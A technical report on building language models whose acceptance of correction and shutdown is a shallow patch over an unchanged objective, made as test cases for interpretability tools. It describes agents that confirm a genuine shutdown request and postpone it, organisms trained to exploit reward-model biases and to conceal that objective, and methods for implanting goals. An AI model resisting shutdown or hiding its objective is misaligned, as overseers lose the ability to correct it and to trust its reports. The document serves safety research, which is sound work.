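# Building language models whose deference to oversight is only a surface patch

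## What a surface patch is and why researchers would build one

A surface patch is a change that makes a language model accept correction and shutdown without changing the outcome it works toward. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own, consistently makes choices that favour finishing its task, and sometimes carries on when someone tells it to stop halfway. Its developers then train it on examples of stopping when told to, and it stops. Training may have changed what the agent works toward, so that its aims now include stopping on request. Or the agent may have kept its old aim and only learned a response to stop requests, which might fail in a situation unlike the training examples. The agent would stop when told in either case, so the developers can't tell which happened just from seeing it stop.

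Agents sometimes keep working after being told to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded agent sessions off partway, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what seven current models did next. The models could check a signature to learn whether the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models mostly stopped. Non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of software tasks and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7%. Some models verified the request and still didn't stop. Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and postponed it anyway. Its stated reason was that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a motive, even when, as here, they suggest that the model was set on finishing its task. Likewise, after training,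 an agent's polite statements about respecting its operator don't show why it stops.

### Why researchers need to know the answer in advance

Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and such a tool might be able to tell whether a model's deference is deep or shallow. The only way to find out how often the tool is right is to test it on models for which researchers already know the answer. Nobody knows the answer for ordinary deployed models, so researchers have to build their own.

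A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a certain trait so that they can study it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues argued that research should start with models built to be deceptive, because a model skilled at deception will evade detection. They also proposed using such models as a testbed for interpretability. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compared them to mice that biologists infect with a disease to try out treatments, and he granted that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans. He also said that a training procedure guarantees that the model fits the training data but not that it does so for the right reason, which is why the coding agent is so hard to interpret.

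Researchers now commonly test tools on models with known answers, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours for this purpose. But a model may not reliably show the behaviour it was built to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and had to beat an unmodified control model by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points.

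A test of deference needs at least two models that defer, one deeply and one shallowly. This report is about the shallow one and uses the following terms. *Deference* means accepting correction, monitoring, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for the model. This is narrower than corrigibility in the literature. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the original 2015 definition, which also requires an agent not to deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures, and to keep itself correctable as it evolves. A model's *objective* is the outcome its choices consistently favour across situations, whatever it writes about itself. An *oversight conflict* is a situation in which deferring means giving up something the model's objective favours. Researchers begin with a *starting model*, which has a known objective that sometimes produces such conflicts.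 They then apply a *patch*, a change meant to add deference without altering the objective. The result is the *patched model*.

Anyone who offers a patched model as the shallow member of a pair claims both that it now defers (*installation*) and that it still has the starting model's objective (*preservation*). If installation fails, the model still resists. If preservation fails, the researchers have retrained the model's objective and may have built the deep member by accident. A tool that correctly answers "deep" will then be marked wrong.

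Installation is easier to check than preservation. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends measuring how often the behaviour appears both on prompts that should trigger it and on matching prompts without the trigger, because a model may have learned to produce the behaviour regardless. A coding agent that halts at random would score well if it were tested only on stop requests. The paper also asks for preservation of general capabilities, such as knowledge and chat quality, but a model could keep all of those and still acquire a new objective.

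If researchers make the deep model by one method and the shallow model by another, an interpretability tool could tell them apart perfectly just by recognising the method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) trained 61 small model organisms with seven techniques and tuned them to show their trait about equally often within each family. Interpretability tools still did much better on some than on others, depending on the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) detected readable traces of narrow training in all 33 organisms it examined. Making the shallow model in several ways partly guards against this problem. Nobody appears to have published a deep and shallow pair built to test such tools, so most of the evidence about the candidate methods comes from experiments that installed other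 behaviours.

### Layers, weights and three kinds of training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position the model carries a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, together with information from earlier positions, and adds its result back. Leaving out the earlier positions, layer $l$ does this:

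$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

The *weights*, or parameters, are the fixed numbers inside the functions $f_l$ and a few other components. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector $h$ with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and assigns higher probabilities to tokens whose vectors match $h$ more closely.

*MetaSteer* (2026) spells out a useful consequence. For two candidate next tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is linear in the final vector:

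$$\log p(\text{stop}) - \log p(\text{continue}) = h \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the stored vector for "stop" minus the one for "continue". Take some invented numbers. If $h \cdot v = -2$, the model is about seven times likelier to continue than to stop. Now add to $h$ some vector $d$ with $d \cdot v = 5$. The gap becomes 3, and stopping is about twenty times likelier than continuing, although every computation before that point is the same as it was. (For longer answers the relation is exact only at the first token where the two answers diverge.) Reversing a single choice can take very little.

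Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and three kinds matter here. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers supply prompts with example responses, and training makes the model more likely to give those responses. To patch the coding agent, they would supply transcripts in which someone asks the agent to stop and it stops.

In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they supply two responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a dispreferred one $y^-$. Training maximises

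$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, typically the same model before fine-tuning (*Psychological Steering in LLMs*, 2025). The expression rewards a model for favouring the preferred response by more than the reference does, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the preference counts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can pick up on response length, a weakness that seems awkward here because "Stopping now" is much shorter than another round of debugging. A careless set of pairs could teach the agent brevity along with deference, or instead of it.

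In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers would give the agent high scores for stopping on request. They specify only the result, and training determines the wording and how the agent gets there.

Some patches leave the original weights unchanged. Of the four recipes covered in later sections, one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Another trains only the late layers, and a third trains a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The fourth trains the model to behave without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) as it did with one.

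### Three senses of "shallow"

People may call a change to a model shallow because it is *late* (it sits in the last layers before the output), *small* (it alters few parameters, or alters them in few independent directions), or *objective-preserving* (it leaves the model's objective unchanged). "Surface patch" means only that the change is objective-preserving. Lateness and smallness describe how somebody built the patch, and inferring anything about the objective from them requires further evidence.

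A change can be confined to a model's late layers without being small or leaving the old objective in place. For example, someone could retrain every weight in the last eight layers of a 32-layer model until the coding agent favours short code over working code in everything it does. That would alter a quarter of the layers and replace the old objective.

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for innocuous-looking training sets that have this effect. Each set held about 150 prompts with responses, which they used during the search to train a low-rank adapter on a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They collected 6,575 such sets covering eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who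 read a sample of the data picked out the side effect 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) include a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible, following an earlier demonstration that training on narrowly bad data can produce broad misbehaviour, though the word "mirage" in the title suggests doubt about how robust that phenomenon is.

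A small change also doesn't have to be confined to the late layers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were effectively unchanged, and the changes were spread about evenly across almost all layers. The changes were also nearly full-rank, meaning that they altered the weight matrices in almost as many independent directions as the matrices allow. In one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, the rank was 99.8% of the maximum. Whether an update counts as small therefore depends on the measure. A reinforcement-learning update changes relatively few parameters but in many directions, while a low-rank adapter can change every entry of a matrix but only along a handful of directions.

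A change that is neither late nor small could also preserve the objective. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged. Developers could fine-tune the whole coding agent this way on transcripts in which it stops on request and on many samples of its own earlier behaviour on tasks where nobody interferes. If the agent then makes the same choices as before on such tasks, they have preserved its objective, however many weights changed. Training might not go that way in practice, but the size of the update doesn't rule it out.

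### If the model always defers, what is left to preserve?

The definition above, which bases a model's objectives on what its choices favour, opens the whole project to an objection. If the patch works perfectly, the agent defers in every oversight conflict, so its choices favour deferring whenever finishing and deferring compete. A critic can say that the agent's objective is now "finish unless told to stop", which never conflicts with oversight, and so perfect installation of the patch means the conflicting objective has not been preserved. Replying that the agent secretly still wants to finish would not help, because the definition excludes any want that never shows up in a choice.

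Thorstad gives an example that points to a better answer. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but conditional on a request, he prefers to drop it. Both preferences are real, and each shows in his behaviour at different moments. On the next walk, if nobody says anything, he will pick up something disgusting again.

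Most of a coding agent's choices are likewise choices in which nobody has asked it to stop. It may have to pick between a quick fix with a 60% chance of working and a slow one with a 90% chance, or between a tidy partial result and a gamble on a complete one. If the starting model accepts triple the running time for the better odds, and the patched model accepts it too, and the match holds over many trade-offs of this sort, then finishing is still what the patched model's choices favour. Preservation becomes a claim about situations where oversight is not at stake, and installation a claim about situations where it is, so the two can both be true. (Designing the trade-offs well is a problem of its own.)

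A model's behaviour before anyone asks it to shut down is harder to classify. Thorstad sets out a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably choose to make pressing less likely. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to shut down, and that a request could change both its beliefs and its preferences. The period before a request is the worry with a patched model, because a patch that taught only the response to requests might leave an agent that stops when told but also favours work plans with fewer check-ins. Those plans would be good evidence that the objective had survived, but they would also count against the claim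 that deference had been installed, since deference includes accepting monitoring.

The starting model's objective may have had a part that affects its behaviour only in conflicts over oversight, such as a preference for staying in operation over being replaced by a newer model. A patch could erase that part, and comparing ordinary coding choices would not reveal the loss.

The other gap concerns the difference between shallow and deep deference. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without a loss of performance. Roughly, at each step the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. A coding agent whose goal of finishing had been transformed this way would work as well as before when left alone and stop when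 told to. A well-made patched model does the same, but in Hudson's agent deference is part of the goal. If the patched model makes the same choices as the original where oversight is not at stake, that can show that the drive to finish survived the patch, but not that deference stayed outside the objective. To show that, researchers have to rely on what they know about how they made the patch, or find stop requests so unlike the training examples that the patched model keeps working where an agent like Hudson's would still stop.

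## The starting model: a known objective that conflicts with oversight

Researchers can't test whether a patch preserves an ordinary assistant's objective, because nobody knows what that objective was before the patch. Developers know which responses they rewarded, but more than one objective can fit the same rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for coins. If researchers patched that agent believing it sought coins, then moved the coin and saw the agent run past it, they would wrongly conclude that the patch had destroyed a coin-seeking objective.

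Watching the assistant for longer helps less than one might hope. *Propensities Please* (2026) discusses honeypots, tests that give a model a realistic-looking chance to advance a hidden goal by misbehaving. A model that takes the bait provides evidence of a bad goal. A model that refrains may only have recognised the test, so the paper counts refraining as no evidence of a good one. (That is slightly too strong. If badly motivated models sometimes take the bait, refraining counts for a little.)

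Researchers therefore implant an objective before they patch anything. The easiest way is to write it into the prompt. Hudson did this with language models that had to write code to pass a series of tests. The models showed far less incorrigible behaviour when the prompt gave a goal rewritten to accept updates than when it gave the original goal. Researchers know the exact wording of a prompted objective, but a starting model needs its objective in the weights. A prompted objective disappears with the prompt, and a patch would only have to outweigh an instruction.

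### Putting the objective into the weights

*Synthetic-document fine-tuning* trains a model on generated texts written as if some fact were true. To implant an objective, researchers use texts that describe the model as having that objective. For the coding agent, an invented evaluation report might describe the agent repeatedly choosing slow, reliable methods over quick ones because it prioritized finishing the task. The report would not include a transcript of the agent at work.

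*AuditBench* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about fictional evaluations of a fictional model called PRISM-4, in which evaluators had observed some unwanted behaviour. Given a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4 but did not describe PRISM-4's behaviour, the model behaved as the documents described. The name in the prompt links the documents to the model's own behaviour, so anyone who patches such a model should keep the name in the prompt for every test. Otherwise the patch may seem to have removed the objective when only the cue is missing.

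Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly training on documents implants false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They asked models for things that depend on those facts indirectly, such as a bakery's budget for oven maintenance, and models trained on the documents used the false temperature in their estimates. These models mostly kept to what they had learned when another model argued against it, and one did so through nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Models that had only read the false fact in a prompt also used it in estimates, but often gave it up when challenged. Documents worked badly for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as a different law of gravity. The claim "This agent puts finishing first" is much more believable, which is encouraging, though a model can hold a belief about itself without acting on it.

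Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether such texts change a model's behaviour. They trained models on documents that discussed, but never demonstrated, a tendency of Claude (Anthropic's model) to reward hack, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Depending on the documents, training could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. If it holds up, descriptions do affect behaviour, but researchers have to measure in which direction.

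Training on demonstrations is more direct. For its other models, *AuditBench* used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model normal elsewhere. The developers produced the demonstrations by prompting a version of Claude to play PRISM-4, and trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation. Someone building the coding agent could do the same with transcripts of it choosing reliable methods, but the agent may learn what to do in those situations without learning anything that carries over to others.

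For DPO, researchers would pair a response that serves the objective with one that serves it less well. Much of what the two share cancels out, and the objective should account for more of the difference. Any of these methods can damage a model's general abilities, though Wang and colleagues found that DPO kept their model organisms closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did.

An automated investigator had more success with the *AuditBench* models trained on documents than with those trained on demonstrations. If the deep and shallow models were built from the same starting model, both would at least have the same traces left by implanting the objective.

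### The reward-model-sycophancy organism

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented implanted objective. Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the quirks of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data.

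Training began with synthetic documents describing reward-model biases (52 in the account of this stage, 51 elsewhere in the write-up). According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid. After this stage, the model had been trained on descriptions of the biases but not yet trained to exploit them.

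Sheshadri and colleagues next built preference pairs by sampling six answers from the model for each of a large set of prompts. They sampled four with instructions to maximise the reward model's score and an opening line in which the model starts planning how to do that, and the other two without either. A classifier listed the biases each answer could have exploited and those it did exploit, and the answer's score was the number of biases on both lists. They then used DPO to train the model to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest, with the instructions and planning removed. Marks and colleagues had instead used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning at this stage.

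A final round of DPO taught the model to conceal its objective. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards, it almost never could. A starting model for a deference patch probably doesn't need this stage, because the model would then have two trained-in restraints, concealment and deference, and it would be harder to tell which one an interpretability tool had found.

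Sheshadri and colleagues removed from the preference data every example where one of five biases applied, so the model had read about these five but had never been trained to act on them. If the preference stage had taught the other 46 as separate habits, exploitation of these five should have stayed the same, but it increased. Learning only to put chocolate in recipes would not lead a model to misname its variables, but learning to favour whatever reward models score highly would.

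But the documents present all the biases together, so the model may have learned something narrower, such as "do the things those documents describe". In a further test, Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model news articles, one of which mentioned a preference absent from the training documents, such as a liking for bullet points. They then asked the model about an unrelated article. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model, and others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that works to please reward models should adopt the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. For the replication, the difference was small, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. For an organism built on Anthropic's Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their model has internalised its objective.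 The evidence supports something broader than habits, but it is weak evidence that the model would pursue the score by means it hadn't read about.

They also found an internal feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations, that was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it processed the original documents. This suggests a shared mechanism, though the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text. It would also be circular to rely on interpretability evidence for a model meant to test interpretability tools.

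Plain supervised fine-tuning on just the high-scoring answers did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it made the model exploit the biases in its training data more, but the five held-out biases *less*, than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that their filter missed some examples involving the held-out biases. Suppose chocolate were a held-out bias and the filter missed one recipe. The high-scoring answer would contain no chocolate, so a model trained to copy it would learn to leave chocolate out. With DPO, the low-scoring answer has no chocolate either, so the comparison teaches the model little about chocolate. Nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, a researcher who checked only the trained biases would have thought that fine-tuning had implanted the objective.

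### Measuring deference before the patch

Sheshadri and colleagues measured exploitation and concealment, but neither shows whether the model would accept correction or shutdown. Researchers have to measure that separately before patching, or they can't tell what the patch changed.

The quickest method is multiple choice. For example, an item might tell the model that its developers plan to retrain it to care less about finishing, and ask whether it (A) agrees or (B) objects. The gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" gives a graded score, and swapping the letters controls for a bias toward "A". Items like these can cover retraining and monitoring as well as shutdown, and researchers also use them to compute steering vectors. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues (2023), using questionnaires, found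 stronger stated preferences for keeping their goals in larger models, and stronger stated preferences for avoiding shutdown in models with more training on human feedback. Those models are now several generations old. The 2026 paper makes a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in made-up scenarios, and warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective. Answering a question about shutdown is also very different from stopping in the middle of a job.

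ShutdownMod gets closer to that by placing stop requests in the middle of recorded agent sessions. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of real developers). They tested six kinds of request at ten points in each task or session, and counted postponing, refusing or continuing the task as non-compliance. They also ran a smaller set of tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check. The table gives non-compliance rates in per cent.

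| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

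On SWE-chat, with the check available, Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of tests, Kimi in 1.8% and DeepSeek in 1.7%. The other four models always complied.

Some of the resistance behind Qwen's 47.5% may have nothing to do with finishing the task, so Qwen may not be a ready-made starting model. In the Terminal-Bench runs with a check, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, and most of those responses came from Qwen. Ignoring a stop request from a stranger is not a failure of deference. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Qwen for none. A model can therefore have a low non-compliance rate because it stops regardless of who asks.

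A cleaner measure counts only the cases where a model had confirmed the signature and still didn't comply. These cases made up 11.4% of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench and 60.8% on SWE-chat, or roughly 0.4% and 0.9% of all tests. By this measure, current models nearly always defer on ordinary tasks.

Models may also score better when they recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for both benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to genuine deployment transcripts. Recorded developer sessions therefore look like the better baseline, although they don't cover what an agent does before a request arrives.

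For agents that only converse, researchers instead have another model grade the replies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses prompts in which a user is thinking of shutting down, replacing or scaling back an AI system. A reply scores 0 if it weighs the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition, 75 if it uses practical-sounding arguments to delay or soften the decision, and 100 if it argues outright for keeping the system. Ye and colleagues use a narrower definition, covering only the model's own shutdown, and count gratitude and farewells as acceptance.

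A weakness of the first rubric is that it can treat correct practical objections as misaligned. One of its sample "misaligned" replies is a warning to a manager that dropping a documentation tool costing $95,000 a year would use up about $180,000 of engineers' time. A decent consultant might raise the same point. Researchers could run matching prompts about software that involves no AI and compare the results to see whether the model defends AI systems in particular or objects to cancelling anything useful.

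### Two conditions on a starting model

The starting model has to pursue its objective across varied tasks, including kinds of task absent from the data used to implant it. It also has to often fail to defer to oversight when deferring would mean giving up something the objective favours. A surface patch is meant to hide this failure to defer while leaving the objective intact, so both must be present before the patch is applied.

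The starting model should fail to stop often, because a perfect test record after patching is then stronger evidence that the patch changed its behavior. If the starting model fails in only 1% of tests, a patch that did nothing would still produce a perfect record in 300 independent tests about one time in twenty. At a failure rate of 50%, that would effectively never happen. A rare failure also leaves little for an interpretability tool to detect, because the patched and unpatched models behave alike in almost all cases.

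The starting model's failures to comply should also come from its objective, and researchers can check this by varying how much stopping interferes with that objective. One of the six ShutdownMod requests includes a statement that the team has cancelled the task and won't use the agent's changes, so an agent trying to finish useful work loses nothing by stopping. With the signature check available, this request produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a bare instruction to stop. The requests also differ in wording, so this result is only suggestive, but a starting model should show the same pattern much more strongly.

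No published model clearly meets both conditions. The reward-model-sycophancy organism comes closest on the objective, but nobody has measured its deference. It might accept shutdown cheerfully if it had learned that reward models score cheerful acceptance highly. One organism from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours*, built on Qwen3-8B, argues against shutting down AI systems when the system prompt says that nobody reviews its replies. But it was trained on examples of that behaviour, which has no known objective behind it. ShutdownMod has so far tested only goals given to the agent in its instructions, and Biyani and colleagues leave model organisms to future work.

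Developers building the coding agent from scratch could implant the objective of finishing tasks by training on documents and preference pairs from many kinds of tasks, keep stop requests out of all the training data, and then run the shutdown tests. If the agent failed to stop, they would have good reason to blame the objective. But it might well stop anyway, since current models do so reliably. The developers could then strengthen the objective and try again, or train the agent directly on examples of ignoring stop requests. Direct training would quickly raise the failure rate, but the agent might learn to ignore stop requests as a habit unrelated to finishing tasks. A patch could then remove the habit and leave the objective intact, and the patched model would contain no conflict for an interpretability tool to detect.

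## How to test that the objective survives the patch

Once a patch makes the coding agent stop when told, its developers still have to show that it puts finishing first.

A tempting shortcut is to take the patch off again. If the agent goes back to ignoring stop requests, the argument runs, then the old objective must have been there all along. But look at what removing the patch does to the weights:

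$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \tau$$

Recovering the old objective by undoing the fine-tuning doesn't show that the objective survived it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) writes every fine-tuned model as $W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{start}} + \tau$, where $\tau$ is whatever the training changed. Subtracting $\tau$ gives back the starting model and its old objective, even if the training had replaced that objective with a preference for short code. Wang and colleagues blend model organisms with the models they came from, using weights $(1-q)W_{\text{start}} + qW_{\text{tuned}}$. Setting $q=0$ also gives back the original model after any fine-tune, just as restoring a backup copy of the old weights would.

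Developers have to test the patched model with the patch on, even if the patch is a separate file they can attach and detach, because a detachable change can evidently alter more than surface behavior. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a pre-trained base model, then added the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. The change transferred false beliefs to the assistant and, in another experiment, a broadly misaligned persona.

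### Choices where nobody interferes

An objective is whatever a model's choices consistently favour, so the most direct test is to compare the choices of the starting and patched models in tasks where oversight is not at stake. Developers write a large set of scenarios in which finishing competes with something else, and count how often each model picks the option that favours finishing. They can also vary how much a model must give up to finish. If the starting model will accept five times the running time for a better chance of success, and the patched model will accept only double, the patch has weakened the preference for finishing, even though both models favour it when it takes little extra time.

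A pass shows that the patched model still favours the old outcome in situations like the ones sampled. Developers have to observe what the model chooses, because its account of its choices may be false. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model organism to conceal its objective.

Each scenario needs more than one sampled answer, because a patched model that has merely become erratic will move towards random choices in every scenario, which looks just like a weakened objective. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers sample them again. Adding more reasoning to the training answers did not fully restore coherence, and changing their tone had no discernible effect, but mixing innocuous data into the training sets for politically slanted economics models brought coherence back to baseline.

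*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that moving an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. Adding a third option that is plainly worse than one of the original two can also change how strongly the model prefers one of those two to the other. Both models should therefore see identical menus, with the positions swapped in half the trials.

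Easy scenarios are the most common cause of false passes. Almost any competent agent prefers a working program to a broken one, so a test full of such choices would pass an agent with a completely different objective. The scenarios have to make the agent choose between finishing the work and each plausible substitute, such as tidy code or the user's approval. Otherwise, an agent that had come to care about praise instead of finishing would pass, because users tend to praise finished work.

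Tests can also produce false alarms, in which the objective seems to have changed but hasn't. A patched agent might treat any mention of a manager as a hint that someone is about to intervene, and pick the cautious option. Its choices would then differ from the starting model's because it was deferring when no one had intervened, even though its drive to finish the task was intact. Running each scenario with and without the manager would reveal this.

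### How close is close enough

No patch will leave every choice unchanged, so developers have to decide in advance how much change they will tolerate. For example, if they set a margin of 5 percentage points, and the model makes the goal-consistent choice in 80% of scenarios before the patch and 78% after it, the observed drop would be within the margin.

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference, and a small study will usually find none. With 40 scenarios per model, the uncertainty around a 2-point drop is about 15 points in either direction, so the patch could have seriously damaged the objective and the developers would still report "no significant difference".

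Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developers must show that the change is smaller than the margin. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop of more than 5 points and one to rule out a rise of more than 5, each at the 5% level. In practice this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. With $n$ independent scenarios per model, the interval in percentage points is roughly

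$$-2 \pm 1.645 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{n} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{n}}$$

With 400 scenarios per model, the interval runs from about −6.7 to +2.7. The lower end is outside the margin, so the developers have shown neither that the objective was preserved nor that it was lost. With 2,000 per model, the interval runs from about −4.1 to +0.1, which is inside the margin, so they have shown preservation. With 3,000, it would run from about −3.7 to −0.3. This excludes zero, so the drop would be statistically significant, but it would still be too small to matter by the standard they set.

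The scenarios have to be independent for this to work. Asking the same question five times measures how much the model's answers to it vary, but those five runs still count as one scenario, as do fifty rewordings of a single database migration.

Giving both models the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number of scenarios needed. Suppose the patch turns a goal-consistent choice into an inconsistent one in 6% of scenarios and does the reverse in 4%. The rates are still 80% and 78%. But because the models agree on the other 90% of scenarios, 400 shared scenarios give an interval for the difference of about −4.6 to +0.6 percentage points, just inside the margin.

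Comparing the models scenario by scenario also reveals differences that don't show up in the averages. Both models could make the goal-consistent choice in 80% of scenarios but still differ in 40%, if the patched model dropped that choice in 20% of scenarios and made it in the 20% where the starting model didn't. Developers can compare this rate of disagreement with the rate between two runs of the starting model to see how much of it could be chance.

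The arithmetic doesn't show whether 5 points is a sensible margin, because that depends on how far the score would drop if the model lost the objective altogether. If it would drop by 40 points, a 5-point drop is a small part of that loss, but if it would drop by only 6, the model could lose most of the objective and still stay within the margin.

### A control that has to fail

To find out how losing the objective affects the score, developers need a control model without it. They can train the starting model to favour something else, such as short code, and then apply the same patch. This control defers just as the patched model does but has a different objective, so the tests are valid only if it fails them. If it scores 77% and the patched model scores 78%, the tests don't detect the objective, and the patched model's pass is no evidence that its objective survived.

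Fine-tuning can be precise enough to build such a control, at least for simple preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* set an open model's tolerance for risk at chosen levels, and the model's choices then matched those levels closely. If fine-tuning can adjust the preference for finishing in the same way, developers could make a series of controls with a tenth, a quarter and half of the preference removed, and find the smallest reduction that the tests detect.

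The control may fail to choose reliable methods because it has forgotten how to program rather than because it has lost the objective, so developers have to check that it is still competent. They should also train the objective out using material that differs from the test scenarios. If a control is trained and tested on the same trade-offs about running time, it will fail easily, and developers will learn little about whether the tests can detect a broader change.

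If the control passes, either the removal didn't work or the tests can't detect it. The developers would have to find out which before using those tests on anything else. A second useful control is the starting model after an equal amount of harmless training, which ought to pass. If it fails, the tests are detecting general degradation from fine-tuning.

### Forced choices and a utility scale

A faster test than working through thousands of coding scenarios is to make the model choose between pairs of short descriptions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated the question with the order swapped.

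They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome $x$ a bell curve of utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. Comparing $x$ with $y$ means dividing the gap between their means by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

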